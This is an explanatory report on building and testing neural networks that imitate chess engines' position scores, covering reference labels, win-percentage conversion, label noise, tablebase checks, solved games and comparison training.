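# Evaluation models trained to imitate game engines: how to build them, measure their agreement and find where they fail

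## What an engine-trained evaluation model is and what it can be compared with

A game engine is a program that scores positions or moves in a game such as chess, usually by searching ahead and evaluating the positions it reaches. An engine-trained evaluation model is a neural network that learns to reproduce those scores, or the ranking of moves they imply, so that it can replace the engine. Researchers train similar networks on the ratings or choices of human experts, and the term "learned evaluator" covers both kinds. Most of the evidence comes from chess, and most of the chess evidence involves Stockfish, a free, volunteer-maintained engine that has been among the strongest in the world for years.

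### Search and evaluation in one position

In the diagram below, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, P for pawn). White is to move.

```
8  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
7  p  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
6  k  p  P  .  .  .  .  .
5  q  r  p  .  b  .  .  .
4  r  p  P  .  .  b  .  .
3  p  P  .  .  .  .  b  .
2  P  .  .  .  K  .  .  .
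1  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

Positions of this kind are named after the mathematician Roger Penrose, and *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) used them as hard puzzles for chess programs. White has only seven legal moves. The king can move to d1, d3, f1 or f3. The b3 pawn can take the rook on a4 (written bxa4), the c4 pawn can take the other rook (cxb5), and the c6 pawn can advance to c7.

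An engine needs two parts to choose among these moves. The first is an evaluation, a function that scores a position without looking ahead. The simplest one counts material, at 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn. Black has 33 points here and White has 4, so White's score is −29 pawns. Engines report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so this would be −2900.

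The second part is search. In the plain form, called minimax, the engine tries each White move, then each Black reply, and evaluates every resulting position. It assumes that Black picks the reply that is worst for White, and it ranks White's moves by the score after that reply. Each half-move is a ply, so this is a search to depth two. After bxa4, Black's best reply by this count is to recapture with the queen, which leaves White at −2500. White's cxb5 also leads to −2500. After a king move, Black has nothing to capture and the score stays at −2900. After c7, a bishop takes the pawn and the score drops to −3000. This toy engine therefore ranks the two rook captures first.

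Stockfish has much more refined versions of the same two parts. The Stockfish FAQ explains that a full search, even at millions of positions per second, would get no deeper than eight or perhaps ten plies. Stockfish searches deeper by cutting off branches that look unpromising. At high depths, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average. This pruning causes it to miss some short checkmates that plain minimax would find. Stockfish evaluates positions with a small neural network, whereas the toy engine counts material.

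### Why anyone replaces an engine with a network

Speed is the obvious reason to train a model to imitate an engine, since the engine has to search to produce each score. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in about 530 million positions, and trained networks to predict the scores. On a sample of opening positions, Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds to score all the moves on a board this way, and the largest network took 57 milliseconds. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the set-up forced Stockfish to spend time on moves it would normally discard. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow for engine tournaments.

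A much smaller network can go inside a search. In August 2020, Stockfish adopted an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE), a design that came from shogi (Japanese chess). It scores a position in under a microsecond. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the developers trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The search that uses it therefore starts from values that already reflect some of what an earlier search found by looking ahead.

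The third use is as a reward model, a learned evaluator that scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The model being trained produces an answer, receives a score, and shifts towards answers that score higher. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve chess puzzles this way. One version of the reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for anything else. The other was the win probability that Ruoss and colleagues' largest network predicted after the move, so a decent second choice received more than a blunder. The graded reward generally worked better, although every model levelled off at 25 to 30 percent of puzzles solved.

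### The learned evaluator, the reference and the ground truth

The toy engine is wrong about the diagram, because White can draw. All of White's pieces stand on light squares. Black's three bishops move on dark squares, so they can never capture a white pawn or check a king that stays on light squares. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns can't move, because they are blocked by one another or by White's pawns. White can therefore move the king between light squares until the fifty-move rule (fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move) ends the game as a draw. The three pawn moves break the barrier and lose, so White should not capture either rook.

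The ground truth is the exact value of each move under perfect play by both sides. In this position, it is a draw for the four king moves and a loss for the other three. It is known here because the position is so rigid, and otherwise mainly for solved games and for chess endings with few pieces. The reference is the engine's score, at a stated version and search budget, that a model is compared with. It only estimates the ground truth. The learned evaluator estimates the reference, so it is two steps from the exact value. Papers do not always distinguish the reference from the ground truth. Ruoss and colleagues call Stockfish's scores "ground truth", but in this report's terms those scores are the reference.

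Suppose two models score the same moves. The numbers for A and B are invented; the toy engine's are those worked out above.

| White's move | Toy engine (reference) | Model A | Model B | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bxa4 | −2500 | −2470 | −2600 | loss |
| cxb5 | −2500 | −2510 | −2650 | loss |
| any king move | −2900 | −2880 | −40 | draw |
| c7 | −3000 | −3010 | −2900 | loss |

Model A agrees closely with the reference, but its top-ranked move loses. Model B is correct, even though it would score badly on any test of agreement. Measurements that involve only the first two levels cannot distinguish B's correct disagreement from an ordinary mistake.

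Something like model B has turned up in practice. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built around a large neural network. Leela was in a lost position but built a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break into. Stockfish evaluated its advantage at 7 pawns after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above 3 pawns for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, without search, gave the position a 76.3 percent chance of a draw, and the game was drawn. One drawn game does not prove that the position was a draw, and Monroe and Chalmers chose the example to show off their network, but a hundred moves without progress are hard to explain otherwise. Fortresses may now be less of a weakness for Stockfish, since its developers claim in the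 release notes for version 18 that it evaluates them significantly better.

A reference engine's evaluation can also change when it searches for longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of language models as chess evaluators, includes a position in which Black is in check and has one legal reply. Stockfish scored it at −637 centipawns, in Black's favour, at a depth of 12 plies, but at depth 18 it found a forced checkmate for Black in eight moves. Two of the six language models gave a score of −30,000, which amounts to announcing mate. That score is correct according to the deeper search, but looks like a gross error when compared with the shallow one. Another model rated the position equal, which is wrong at either depth. The engine's version matters too. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, reports a difference of 0.79 pawns between Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 12 on a single position.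 A report of agreement with Stockfish is therefore incomplete unless it states both the version and the search depth.

### Centipawns and win percentage

A centipawn was originally a hundredth of a pawn's worth of material. Stockfish now ties the unit to results, so that a score of 100 centipawns means a 50 percent chance of winning against an equally strong engine. The developers refit the scale as the engine changes, so raw scores from different versions are not in quite the same unit. For example, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a revision of 1 September 2026 that turned a former 78 centipawns into roughly 100 without affecting play.

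Centipawns have another drawback for anyone who wants to compare moves. Lichess, a free chess site, points out that a player who loses 300 centipawns in an equal position has blundered badly, while the same loss in a game already won hardly matters. Lichess therefore converts the engine's score to a win percentage on a scale from 0 to 100:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

The first pawn of advantage raises the win percentage by about 9 points, from 50 at a score of 0 to 59.1 at a score of 100. The sixth pawn adds about 4 points, from 86.3 at 500 to 90.1 at 600. In Lichess's example, a drop from 0 to −300 lowers the win percentage by 25 points, while a drop from 1000 to 700 lowers it by under 5. At a win percentage of W, one extra centipawn adds 0.00368208 × W × (100 − W) / 100 points. This increase is greatest when W is 50 and approaches zero as W nears 0 or 100.

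The choice of unit thus determines which differences count as large. A model trained or tested on centipawns is penalised heavily for errors in positions that are already decided. Converting to win percentage nearly eliminates those errors and makes small errors in level positions more prominent.

Lichess fitted the constant in the formula to games among strong amateurs rated about 2300, so it reflects play at that level. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a Lichess analysis that started from around 4,500 recent games, found that the curve underestimates how well grandmasters do with a given advantage. The relation is also different between equal copies of Stockfish. If a side with a 100-centipawn advantage wins half the games and draws almost all the rest, its expected score is about 75 percent, well above the 59 percent on the Lichess curve.

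The name "win percentage" is also a little misleading, because the figure makes sense only as an expected score in which a draw counts as half a win. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) discusses this convention. Stockfish's developers say that a score of 0 means an almost certain draw between strong engines, yet the formula converts it to 50. A wild position that either side may win can also come out at 50. Leela's networks have distinguished the two cases since July 2019 by predicting wins, draws and losses separately.

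### Gaps, regimes and proxy failure

Choosing a move means comparing moves, so the differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. The reference gap is the difference between the reference's scores for two moves in the same position. The toy engine's gap for bxa4 against Kf3 in the diagram is −2500 − (−2900) = +400 centipawns. The score gap is the same difference between the learned evaluator's scores, which is +410 for model A and −2560 for model B. The sign of a gap shows which move is ranked higher, and its size shows by how much.

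In win percentage, the toy engine's gap of 400 centipawns shrinks to less than a hundredth of a point, because the engine scores both moves as almost certain losses. Model B's gap is about −46 points, and the true gap is −50, counting a draw as 50 and a loss as 0. It is often sensible to discard pairs with a tiny reference gap as too close to call, but here that would remove the pair on which the reference fails.

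A model's reliability may depend on the kind of position. A regime is a set of positions that share a property, such as the phase of the game, a change in the rules or rarity in the training data. For example, positions where one side has three or more bishops form a regime that includes the one in the diagram and almost never occurs in ordinary games. A regime has to be defined before the model is scored, because a set assembled afterwards from the positions the model got wrong will show a high error rate however good the model is.

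If model A is used as the reward for training a chess player, the player earns 410 centipawns more for bxa4 than for a king move. Training therefore pushes it towards the capture, which changes its result in this position from a draw to a loss. This is a proxy failure, a case in which a higher score from the learned evaluator no longer means a better move by the reference or the ground truth. Here the failure shows up only against the ground truth. Checking the training run against the toy engine would not reveal it, because the player has improved by that engine's scores.

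### Imitation and self-play

Not every strong evaluation network learned from an engine's scores. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, used self-play, and Zahavy and colleagues give a compact account of the procedure. A network with random initial parameters takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each move, and a value v that predicts the result of the game. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, a long series of simulated lines of play. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well so far, or that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the value back up the line. The visits to each candidate move give a second set of probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw,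 −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p

The first term trains the network to predict the actual result, and the second trains its move probabilities to match those of the search. An imitator of Stockfish is trained on Stockfish's score in place of z. It therefore learns the engine's errors too, so if Stockfish consistently misjudges fortresses, a perfect imitator will do the same. A self-play network's errors come instead from the games it happened to play. If it disagrees with Stockfish, as in the fortress game, it has not failed at its training task, because it was not trained to match Stockfish.

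The two methods overlap more than this suggests. The second term of AlphaZero's loss trains the network to imitate the program's own search. Monroe and Chalmers trained their networks only on a fixed collection of games from an older self-play run. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that imitating a search is poor training for playing without one. The search's visit counts are only a noisy guide to the move that a player without search should choose. The training positions also come from games played with search, and a weaker player without it will reach different ones. Both objections apply to a network that imitates Stockfish and then plays without search.

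Stockfish's developers have also trained its evaluation network on Leela's scores. For version 14, they used billions of positions scored by Leela together with billions scored by Stockfish. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, they used hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Today's Stockfish is therefore in part a model trained to imitate Leela's evaluations, with a very deep search on top, so agreement between the two engines about a position is not independent confirmation.

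## Choosing the reference and measuring its own error

Changing any of the reference engine's settings changes some of the labels. Before scoring anything, a researcher has to fix the engine's version and search limit, choose whether to search each position once or search every move separately, and decide how to handle forced mates and ties.

### The engine's version

A newer version of the engine can change a label by several percentage points. For one position in *Neural Networks for Chess*, Stockfish 11 gives a score of +0.25 and Stockfish 14 gives +1.12, which convert to win percentages of 52 and 60. A network that reproduced Stockfish 11 perfectly would be 8 points off on this position if its test labels came from Stockfish 14.

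Some of the difference between two versions' scores may come only from a change of unit. When Stockfish tied its scores to winning chances in version 15.1, they came out a bit lower than in version 15, according to the announcement that feistyram and darmar (2025) quote in the forum thread *Stockfish evaluation*. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, programmers can rescale an engine's evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. Such rescaling changes the gaps between scores but not the order of the moves, so a dataset of scores should not mix versions even if they would choose the same moves.

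### Time, depth or nodes

A time limit is easy to set, but the resulting labels are hard to reproduce. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network on the data of Ruoss and colleagues but concluded that they could not regenerate the labels, because a 50-millisecond search gets further on a faster chip. They instead tested their network against Stockfish 17 at a depth of 20 plies. A depth limit also lets the search time vary with the position, since an endgame and an opening may need different amounts of time for moves of similar quality.

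The depth an engine reports is nominal, however, because the engine prunes so many branches. *Chess AI* (2021) tests Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a composed position in which White can force checkmate. At depth 30, the engine scored the position 2.84 pawns in Black's favour, so a dataset labelled at that depth would give White a win percentage of 26 when the correct label is 100. In a corrected version of the puzzle, the mate is 30 plies deep, but the engine reached a nominal depth of 37 before it found the winning move.

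The third option is to limit the number of positions, or nodes, that the engine searches. This makes the amount of search independent of the processor's speed. For this reason, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) switched to a node limit for their later experiments in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. However, the same node count can produce very different playing strength in different engines. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Stockfish needed about 4.1 million nodes to play as well as Leela did with 400.

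Even a node limit does not fully determine a label, because engines keep the results of earlier searches in memory. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used Leela with 1,500 nodes both as a player and, in a separate copy, as the judge of positions. The paper reports that the judge was stronger in practice, because it evaluated positions several times per move for different statistics, and the stored results had the same effect as a higher node limit. Anyone who labels positions in sequence should therefore clear this memory between them, or the labels will depend on the order of the file.

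### One search per position or one per move

A single search of a position returns the best move and its score, but no comparable scores for the moves the engine discarded early. Ruoss and colleagues scored every move by searching each one separately, which meant spending time on hopeless moves.

Stockfish plays much worse when it evaluates each legal move separately, as it did to produce the labels, than when it searches the whole board as usual. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Stockfish 16 rated 2711 ± 18 Elo with 50 milliseconds per legal move and 2935 ± 23 with 1.5 seconds for the whole board, which is about the same total time. A lead of 224 points corresponds to an expected score of about 78 percent. A puzzle test would hardly have revealed this difference, since the two settings solved 99.8 and 100 percent of the puzzles, respectively.

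Ruoss and colleagues also labelled each position as a whole, using a single 50-millisecond search, but the score of the best move comes from a comparison that took about 30 times as long. The two labels for a position can differ, and a network trained on one will look slightly wrong when tested on the other.

Stockfish has a setting, called MultiPV, that ranks several moves within a single search. The Stockfish FAQ recommends leaving it at 1 for the strongest play, since every extra line takes resources away from finding the best move. *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish measurements, reports that version 15.1 lost 97 Elo with two lines and 235 with five, in games with a minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. At a fixed depth, extra lines gain Elo instead, because the engine can take as long as it needs to reach that depth. So MultiPV labels come from a weaker search than single-line labels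 when time is limited, and from a stronger one when depth is fixed.

MultiPV can also change which positions a test includes. Mészáros and colleagues measured how often their network's move was among the engine's top three in 1,000 positions with unusual material, such as three white queens. When they asked the engine for three moves, 819 positions had enough legal moves to be included, and the network succeeded in 39.5 percent of them. When they asked for ten moves and took the first three, only 545 positions remained, and the success rate fell to about 25 percent. The positions that dropped out were mostly late endings with few legal moves, where a match is easier.

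### Forced mates and ties

When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues assigned all of these cases a win percentage of 100, so their labels don't teach a model to prefer mate in two to mate in twenty. Where several moves tied for the highest score, they picked one arbitrarily as the best move. Any move that keeps a forced mate can therefore be labelled the best. A model or newer engine that chooses a different mating move is then marked wrong, even if its move mates faster. Storing all the tied moves, and the distance to mate alongside the win percentage, avoids both problems with little overhead.

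Engines also score near-certain wins differently. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* reports that Leela gives the extreme values −1 and 1 only when it finds a forced mate. Stockfish follows a different policy, which inflated the differences between its own evaluations in that study compared with Leela's. A comparison across engines should therefore leave out decided positions or report them separately.

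### How much the labels change

To calibrate their new reference, Mészáros and colleagues ran Stockfish 17 with eight limits. They compared its moves with the Stockfish 16 labels on 100 ordinary positions, and with the first move of the published solution on 1,000 puzzles.

| Limit for Stockfish 17 | Same move as the Stockfish 16 label | Correct first move in puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 61% | 98.8% |
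| 0.5 seconds | 62% | 99.2% |
| 1 second | 63% | 99.2% |
| 1.5 seconds | 63% | 99.4% |
| Depth 10 | 52% | 97.2% |
| Depth 15 | 62% | 98.8% |
| Depth 20 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Depth 30 | 64% | 99.4% |

Searching beyond about depth 15 barely brings the newer engine closer to the older one's labels. This may be because ordinary positions often have several moves of nearly equal value, so a tiny change in the scores can swap the top two. That would explain why the engine is almost always right on the Lichess puzzles, which are selected to have only one good move (or several mates). Arbitrary choices among tied moves may also account for some of the mismatches, but Mészáros and colleagues did not separate the causes.

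These figures affect how to interpret a model's score. The network of Mészáros and colleagues chose Stockfish 17's depth-20 move in 57 of the same 100 positions, but Stockfish 17 itself matched the network's training labels in only 63. With 100 positions, the margin of error on each figure is about 10 points either way, so the sample is too small to show whether the network disagrees with Stockfish 17 more than two versions of Stockfish disagree with each other.

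Mészáros and colleagues also note that Stockfish is not entirely deterministic and attribute this partly to its neural network. A fixed network gives the same output for the same input, so more likely sources are a time limit on the search or several threads sharing memory. Running Stockfish on a single thread with a node limit removes both.

### Endgame tablebases

Two settings of an engine can agree and both be wrong, so finding out how often the reference is wrong requires exact values. For chess, these come from tablebases, which list the result with best play for every position with few pieces. Programmers build tablebases by starting from the positions where the game is over, marking the positions that lead there by force, and working backwards until they have covered every such position.

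Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to study mistakes by human players. They extracted every position with at most six pieces from about 200 million amateur games and a million tournament games, and looked up the value of each legal move. They counted a move as an error if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded positions that the player had already lost, because no move can make them worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by strong players.

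They considered using an engine to define the errors but decided against it. An engine may score one move higher than another even when both lead to the same result, with perfect play and in practice, and it is then hard to call the lower-scored move an error. In the Penrose position, for example, all four king moves draw, so any order in which an engine ranked them would be meaningless.

The same method works on a reference engine. The researcher gives it a sample of tablebase positions at the labelling budget and counts how often its top move worsens the exact value. The count needs a baseline because some positions are easier to get wrong than others. If a position has *n* legal moves and *b* of them are errors, a player who picks at random errs with probability *b/n*. In the Penrose position this is 3/7. Anderson and colleagues found that positions with exactly one available error and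 positions with exactly one correct move were especially common in their data, and an average over both kinds would describe neither.

The engine should run without access to any tablebase during this test. Leela, for example, can use one, and its scores for these positions would then be exact even if its evaluation elsewhere were poor. The test can show that a reference makes errors, but it covers only simple endings, so an engine that passes may still misjudge a crowded middlegame.

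### Solved games

Exact values are available for more positions in some other games. Connect Four is small enough for a program to compute the value of any position, so researchers can count a learned evaluator's errors directly. With perfect play, the first player wins only by starting in the centre column.

Othello is a harder case. *Othello Is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) presents a weak solution, which shows that perfect play ends in a draw. A weak solution gives the value of the starting position and a strategy with which both players can achieve that value from the start. The paper distinguishes this from an ultra-weak solution, which gives only the value of the starting position, and a strong solution, which gives the value of every position that can arise.

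A weak solution needs only one good move at each of the perfect player's turns, and the proof doesn't have to value the others. The reply to an opponent's move must avoid defeat but need not be the best one. Takizawa's program therefore never loses, but it isn't guaranteed to punish a blunder. Takizawa proposes the name "semi-strong" for a solution that always finds the best move, and leaves such a solution for future work.

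The values in the proof are also coarse. Takizawa searched for the exact winning margin in discs only within a window of at most three discs either side of a draw. If the margin was larger, the search stopped once it had established a lower bound. That bound shows who wins, but it can't serve as a label for a model that predicts the margin.

Late positions are more useful for testing. For the proof, a modified version of Edax, a strong Othello engine, solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. It searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total, or about a billion for each one solved. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz core would take roughly half a minute on average to solve one, though close positions take far longer and finding exact margins would add more time. A test set of a few thousand late positions, with every legal move solved exactly, is therefore feasible.

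Takizawa also noticed that Edax took a surprisingly long time to solve some positions with a seemingly large advantage. Takizawa suggests this may be because Edax's evaluation function makes large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. If so, an error rate measured on normal Othello games would understate Edax's error on unusual positions.

### Positions that the engine misjudges

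Most chess positions have no exact value to look up, so the evidence that an engine is wrong comes from how the game went and from other programs. In the fortress game described by Monroe and Chalmers, their network gave 92.8 percent of its move probability to Kg7, the only move that draws. It also predicted a 2.2 percent chance of a win for Leela's side, which with half the draw probability gives an expected score of about 40 percent. Stockfish's evaluation converts to 7 percent on the Lichess curve. A test with Stockfish as the reference would record a 33-point error for the network, even though the network's judgement was probably better.

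Monroe and Chalmers give a second example, in which Leela, as Black, advanced a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. The network had given this move the highest probability, 37 percent, and predicted that Black would win 40.3 percent of the time and lose 5.6 percent. Leela won the game. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation turned in Black's favour only several moves later. This example is more persuasive because it includes a control. Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2 so that the rook could no longer be trapped. Although this left Black a pawn better off, the predicted wins fell to 17.1 percent and the probability of b4 to under 5 percent, so the network's evaluation evidently depended on the trap.

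Such examples turn up by luck, but we can also look for errors systematically without knowing any exact values. Swapping the colours of all the pieces, reflecting the board from top to bottom and giving the other side the move leaves the game unchanged, so the engine should give the same score to the player whose turn it is. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* applies similar logical constraints to Leela and Stockfish and reports failures for both. A violation proves that at least one of the two scores is wrong, even if we don't know which. However, an engine that misjudges fortresses in the same way for both colours passes the test.

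### Value for whom

An exact value describes what perfect players would achieve, which may be far from what actual players achieve. Opening in the centre column of Connect Four wins for the first player with perfect play, but when Flick and colleagues had a deliberately weak program play both sides, the first player won only 63.1 percent of 290 games with that opening. After openings in the other columns, which do not win with perfect play, the first player won between 32 and 45 percent of games.

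Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, found a similar difference between engines and people. The study is mainly about how much a weak player gains when a strong engine suggests one or two moves. Keren played out games between copies of Stockfish set to a nominal rating of 1500, and fitted a curve for each move number that converts the engine's expected score into the games' average result. To estimate how far the findings apply to people, Keren compared the results with those of Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520 who had reached the same advantage.

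| Calibrated expected score | Engine, from move 15 | Humans, from move 15 | Engine, from move 30 | Humans, from move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Humans scored about 0.08 less on average, and the gap grew with the size of the advantage and the length of the game. Keren attributes the gap to calculation errors and time pressure. The comparison is loose because Stockfish's nominal 1500 and a Lichess rating of 1500 are on different scales. Stockfish's own strength settings don't form a consistent scale either. Flick and colleagues ran matches with Stockfish 15.1 in which the 2000 setting won all 200 games against the lowest setting, while the supposedly stronger 2500 setting scored only 93.9 percent against the same opponent.

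The right reference value depends on how the model will be used. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a study that trained networks to predict human moves, used Stockfish's evaluations to estimate how likely human players were to win from a position. A coaching program needs such an estimate, but a model meant to replace an engine's evaluation does not. The choice can also affect which move counts as best. Anderson and colleagues mention "speculative play", in which a player picks, from several drawing moves, the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. The tablebase scores all those moves as equal, but their results in actual games would differ.

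One could try to get such values directly by having the intended players play out a position many times and using the average result as the label. This takes many games, as experiments by Flick and colleagues show. They had Stockfish 15.1 play 17,400 games against itself at three strength settings, with 290 games for each forced opening at each setting. They found no reliable evidence that the relative merits of the openings changed between settings, even though the best first move for White appeared to be 1.e4 at the lowest setting, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest. With 290 games, the 95 percent interval for a single opening's win rate is about 11 points wide, which is enough to change the order of openings of similar quality.

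They then simulated the experiment with ten openings whose true win rates had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The opening that ranked first after 290 games was truly the best in about 44 percent of the simulations. Raising that figure to 80 percent took about 5,000 games per opening. Real rankings of this kind are probably less reliable, because 3 points is near the top of the range that Flick and colleagues estimated for White's first moves and above their estimates for Black's replies. A shortlist is easier to get right, since the best opening was among the first three in 78 percent of the simulations.

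The absolute results also differed between set-ups. When Flick and colleagues repeated the games on a faster computer with a newly written program, the share of draws at the lowest setting rose from 1.1 to 18.8 percent. Because they had changed both at once, they could not tell which was responsible.

### Measuring the noise level

The practical answer to most of these problems is to label part of the data twice and see how much changes.

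1. Draw a random sample of positions from the test set, separately for each regime of interest. A thousand positions give an agreement rate to within about 3 points.
2. Score every legal move with the settings used for the full dataset, on one thread and with the engine's memory cleared between positions.
3. Score the same moves again with a much larger budget, such as ten times the nodes, and change nothing else.
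4. For each pair of moves, record whether the reference gap changed sign and by how many points of win percentage it moved. Group the pairs by the size of the original gap.
5. Record also how much the first labels' best move gives up according to the second labels. Swapping two equally good moves then costs nothing.

The results give the reference's noise level for that dataset. Suppose the larger budget reverses 20 percent of the pairs whose gap was under 2 points, and 1 percent of those whose gap was over 10. If a model also reverses 20 percent of the small gaps, its error there can't be distinguished from the reference's own. If it reverses 8 percent of the large gaps, the reference's error doesn't explain most of those reversals.

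The model's measured error in the scores can be roughly corrected for errors in the labels. Let *s* be the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of labels, and *d* the same measure between the model and the first set. If the second set is much more accurate, *s* is approximately the error in the first. If the model's errors are also unrelated to those in the labels, the squares of the two errors add, so the model's own error is √(*d*² − *s*²). With *s* at 4 points and *d* at 5, that is 3 points. This second assumption is doubtful for a model trained on the first set, because it may have learned some of the mistakes in those labels, so the model is worth comparing with the second set too. If the model is closer to the second set than the first set is, it has averaged out some of the noise in its training data.

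Labelling positions twice with the same engine, at two search budgets, finds only the errors that a longer search corrects. A very long search did not correct Stockfish's evaluation of the fortress, so the two labels would have been nearly the same and both wrong, and the measured noise would have been close to zero. A second engine can catch some of these errors, as long as its evaluation was not trained on the first engine's scores. A sample of tablebase positions gives a check that does not depend on any engine.

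## Training on scores, rankings or best moves

Suppose a reference engine estimates win percentages of 62 for move a, 60 for move b and 35 for move c. A researcher can train a network to reproduce these scores, to reproduce the ranking (a over b, a over c, b over c), or only to pick the best move, a. The ranking leaves out that a and b are nearly equal while c is a serious mistake. The best move alone also leaves out the order of b and c. Early researchers often trained on rankings because their labels came from human experts, who routinely choose moves but rarely score them.

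### Comparison training

Comparison training began with backgammon. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro gave a network two positions that a player could reach on the same turn and trained it to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was. A record of an expert's games already contains these labels, since the move the expert chose counts as better than every other legal move. The pairs also include many bad moves, without which a network tends to give every position a high score.

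Tesauro's network for comparing two positions passes each one through its own copy of the same half-network, which reduces the position to a single number. The output depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so the network can't rank a above b, b above c, and c above a, and swapping the two positions can't change which one it ranks higher. After training, one copy alone can score a position.

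Tesauro trained these networks on 400 games in which he had played both sides, and tested how often they picked his move. In the largest and hardest category of positions, they did so 65 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for his earlier networks, which scored moves one at a time. With 200 test positions in each category, that difference is only about one and a half standard errors. Results against Gammontool, a commercial program, are slightly better evidence. The new networks won 64 percent of 2,000 games and the old ones 59 percent of 500. The new networks also had a simpler description of the board and about 300 weights instead of 8,000, so more than the training target had changed.

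The method had its greatest influence in shogi. Kunihito Hoki used it to tune the evaluation function of his program Bonanza, which won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006, and most top shogi programs soon adopted his approach. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) reports that Bonanza had about 50 million parameters, which Hoki fitted to some 50,000 professional games. By comparison, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, had 8,150 parameters, mostly adjusted by hand.

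### The update rule

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess*, give a simple version of the rule. Their evaluation is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of rooks each side has. Let φ(s) be the list of feature values in position s, and w the list of weights. Let s₁ be the position after the expert's move, and let S be the set of positions after other legal moves that the current weights score higher than s₁. The new weights are

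w + (1/|S|) Σ (φ(s₁) − φ(sᵢ)), summed over the positions sᵢ in S

Features that are more common after the expert's move gain weight, and those more common after the moves wrongly scored above it lose weight. If the expert's move already has the top score, the weights stay the same.

Suppose the rule is trained on the Penrose position alone, where the expert plays Kf3, and the features are the toy engine's piece counts, with a weight of −5 for each black rook. Immediately after either rook capture, Black has one rook instead of two, so both captures score 5 points more than Kf3. The update raises the rook's weight by 1, to −4. After five updates the weight reaches 0, the captures no longer score higher, and training stops. The piece counts cannot represent a fortress, so the rule can match the expert only by distorting the value of a rook. In a real training set, many ordinary positions in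 which winning a rook is correct would pull the weight back.

Features taken straight after a move can also be misleading in the middle of an exchange. If White plays bxa4, for example, Black's queen recaptures. Tseng and colleagues therefore search a few plies beyond each move and use the features of the last position in the principal variation, the best line the search finds for both sides. For bxa4, they use the position after the recapture, in which White has lost a pawn.

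They trained on a million positions from expert games, using a three-ply search. The resulting weights scored 86.6 percent over 2,142 games against the weights they had previously tuned by hand. Searching deeper during training generally helped up to four plies, but the evaluations with the largest feature sets gained almost nothing from the fourth ply.

### Comparing positions from different games

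*DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2016) applies the same idea to positions that are not alternatives to each other. It paired a random position from a game that White won with one from a game that Black won, and trained a network to tell which was which. No engine or expert ranked the positions. They came from 640,000 games between chess programs, with the draws discarded and ten positions taken from each remaining game. The resulting 3.9 million positions allowed about 6.5 trillion pairs.

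DeepChess compares positions without scoring them, so David and colleagues changed the search to store the best position found so far instead of the best score. They replaced the hand-tuned evaluation in Falcon, a strong chess program, with the network. The new version scored 51.5 points in 100 games against the original, although its evaluation was four times slower, and 63.5 in 100 when it had four times as long to think. Unlike Tesauro's design, DeepChess mixes the features of the two positions in its later layers, so its comparisons may be inconsistent.

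The network was right on 98.0 percent of the pairs held out from training. This is surprisingly high for random positions, since some come from soon after the opening, when the game may still be level. David and colleagues describe setting aside individual positions. If they did not set aside whole games, other positions from the same games remained in the training data, and the network may have done well partly by recognising the games.

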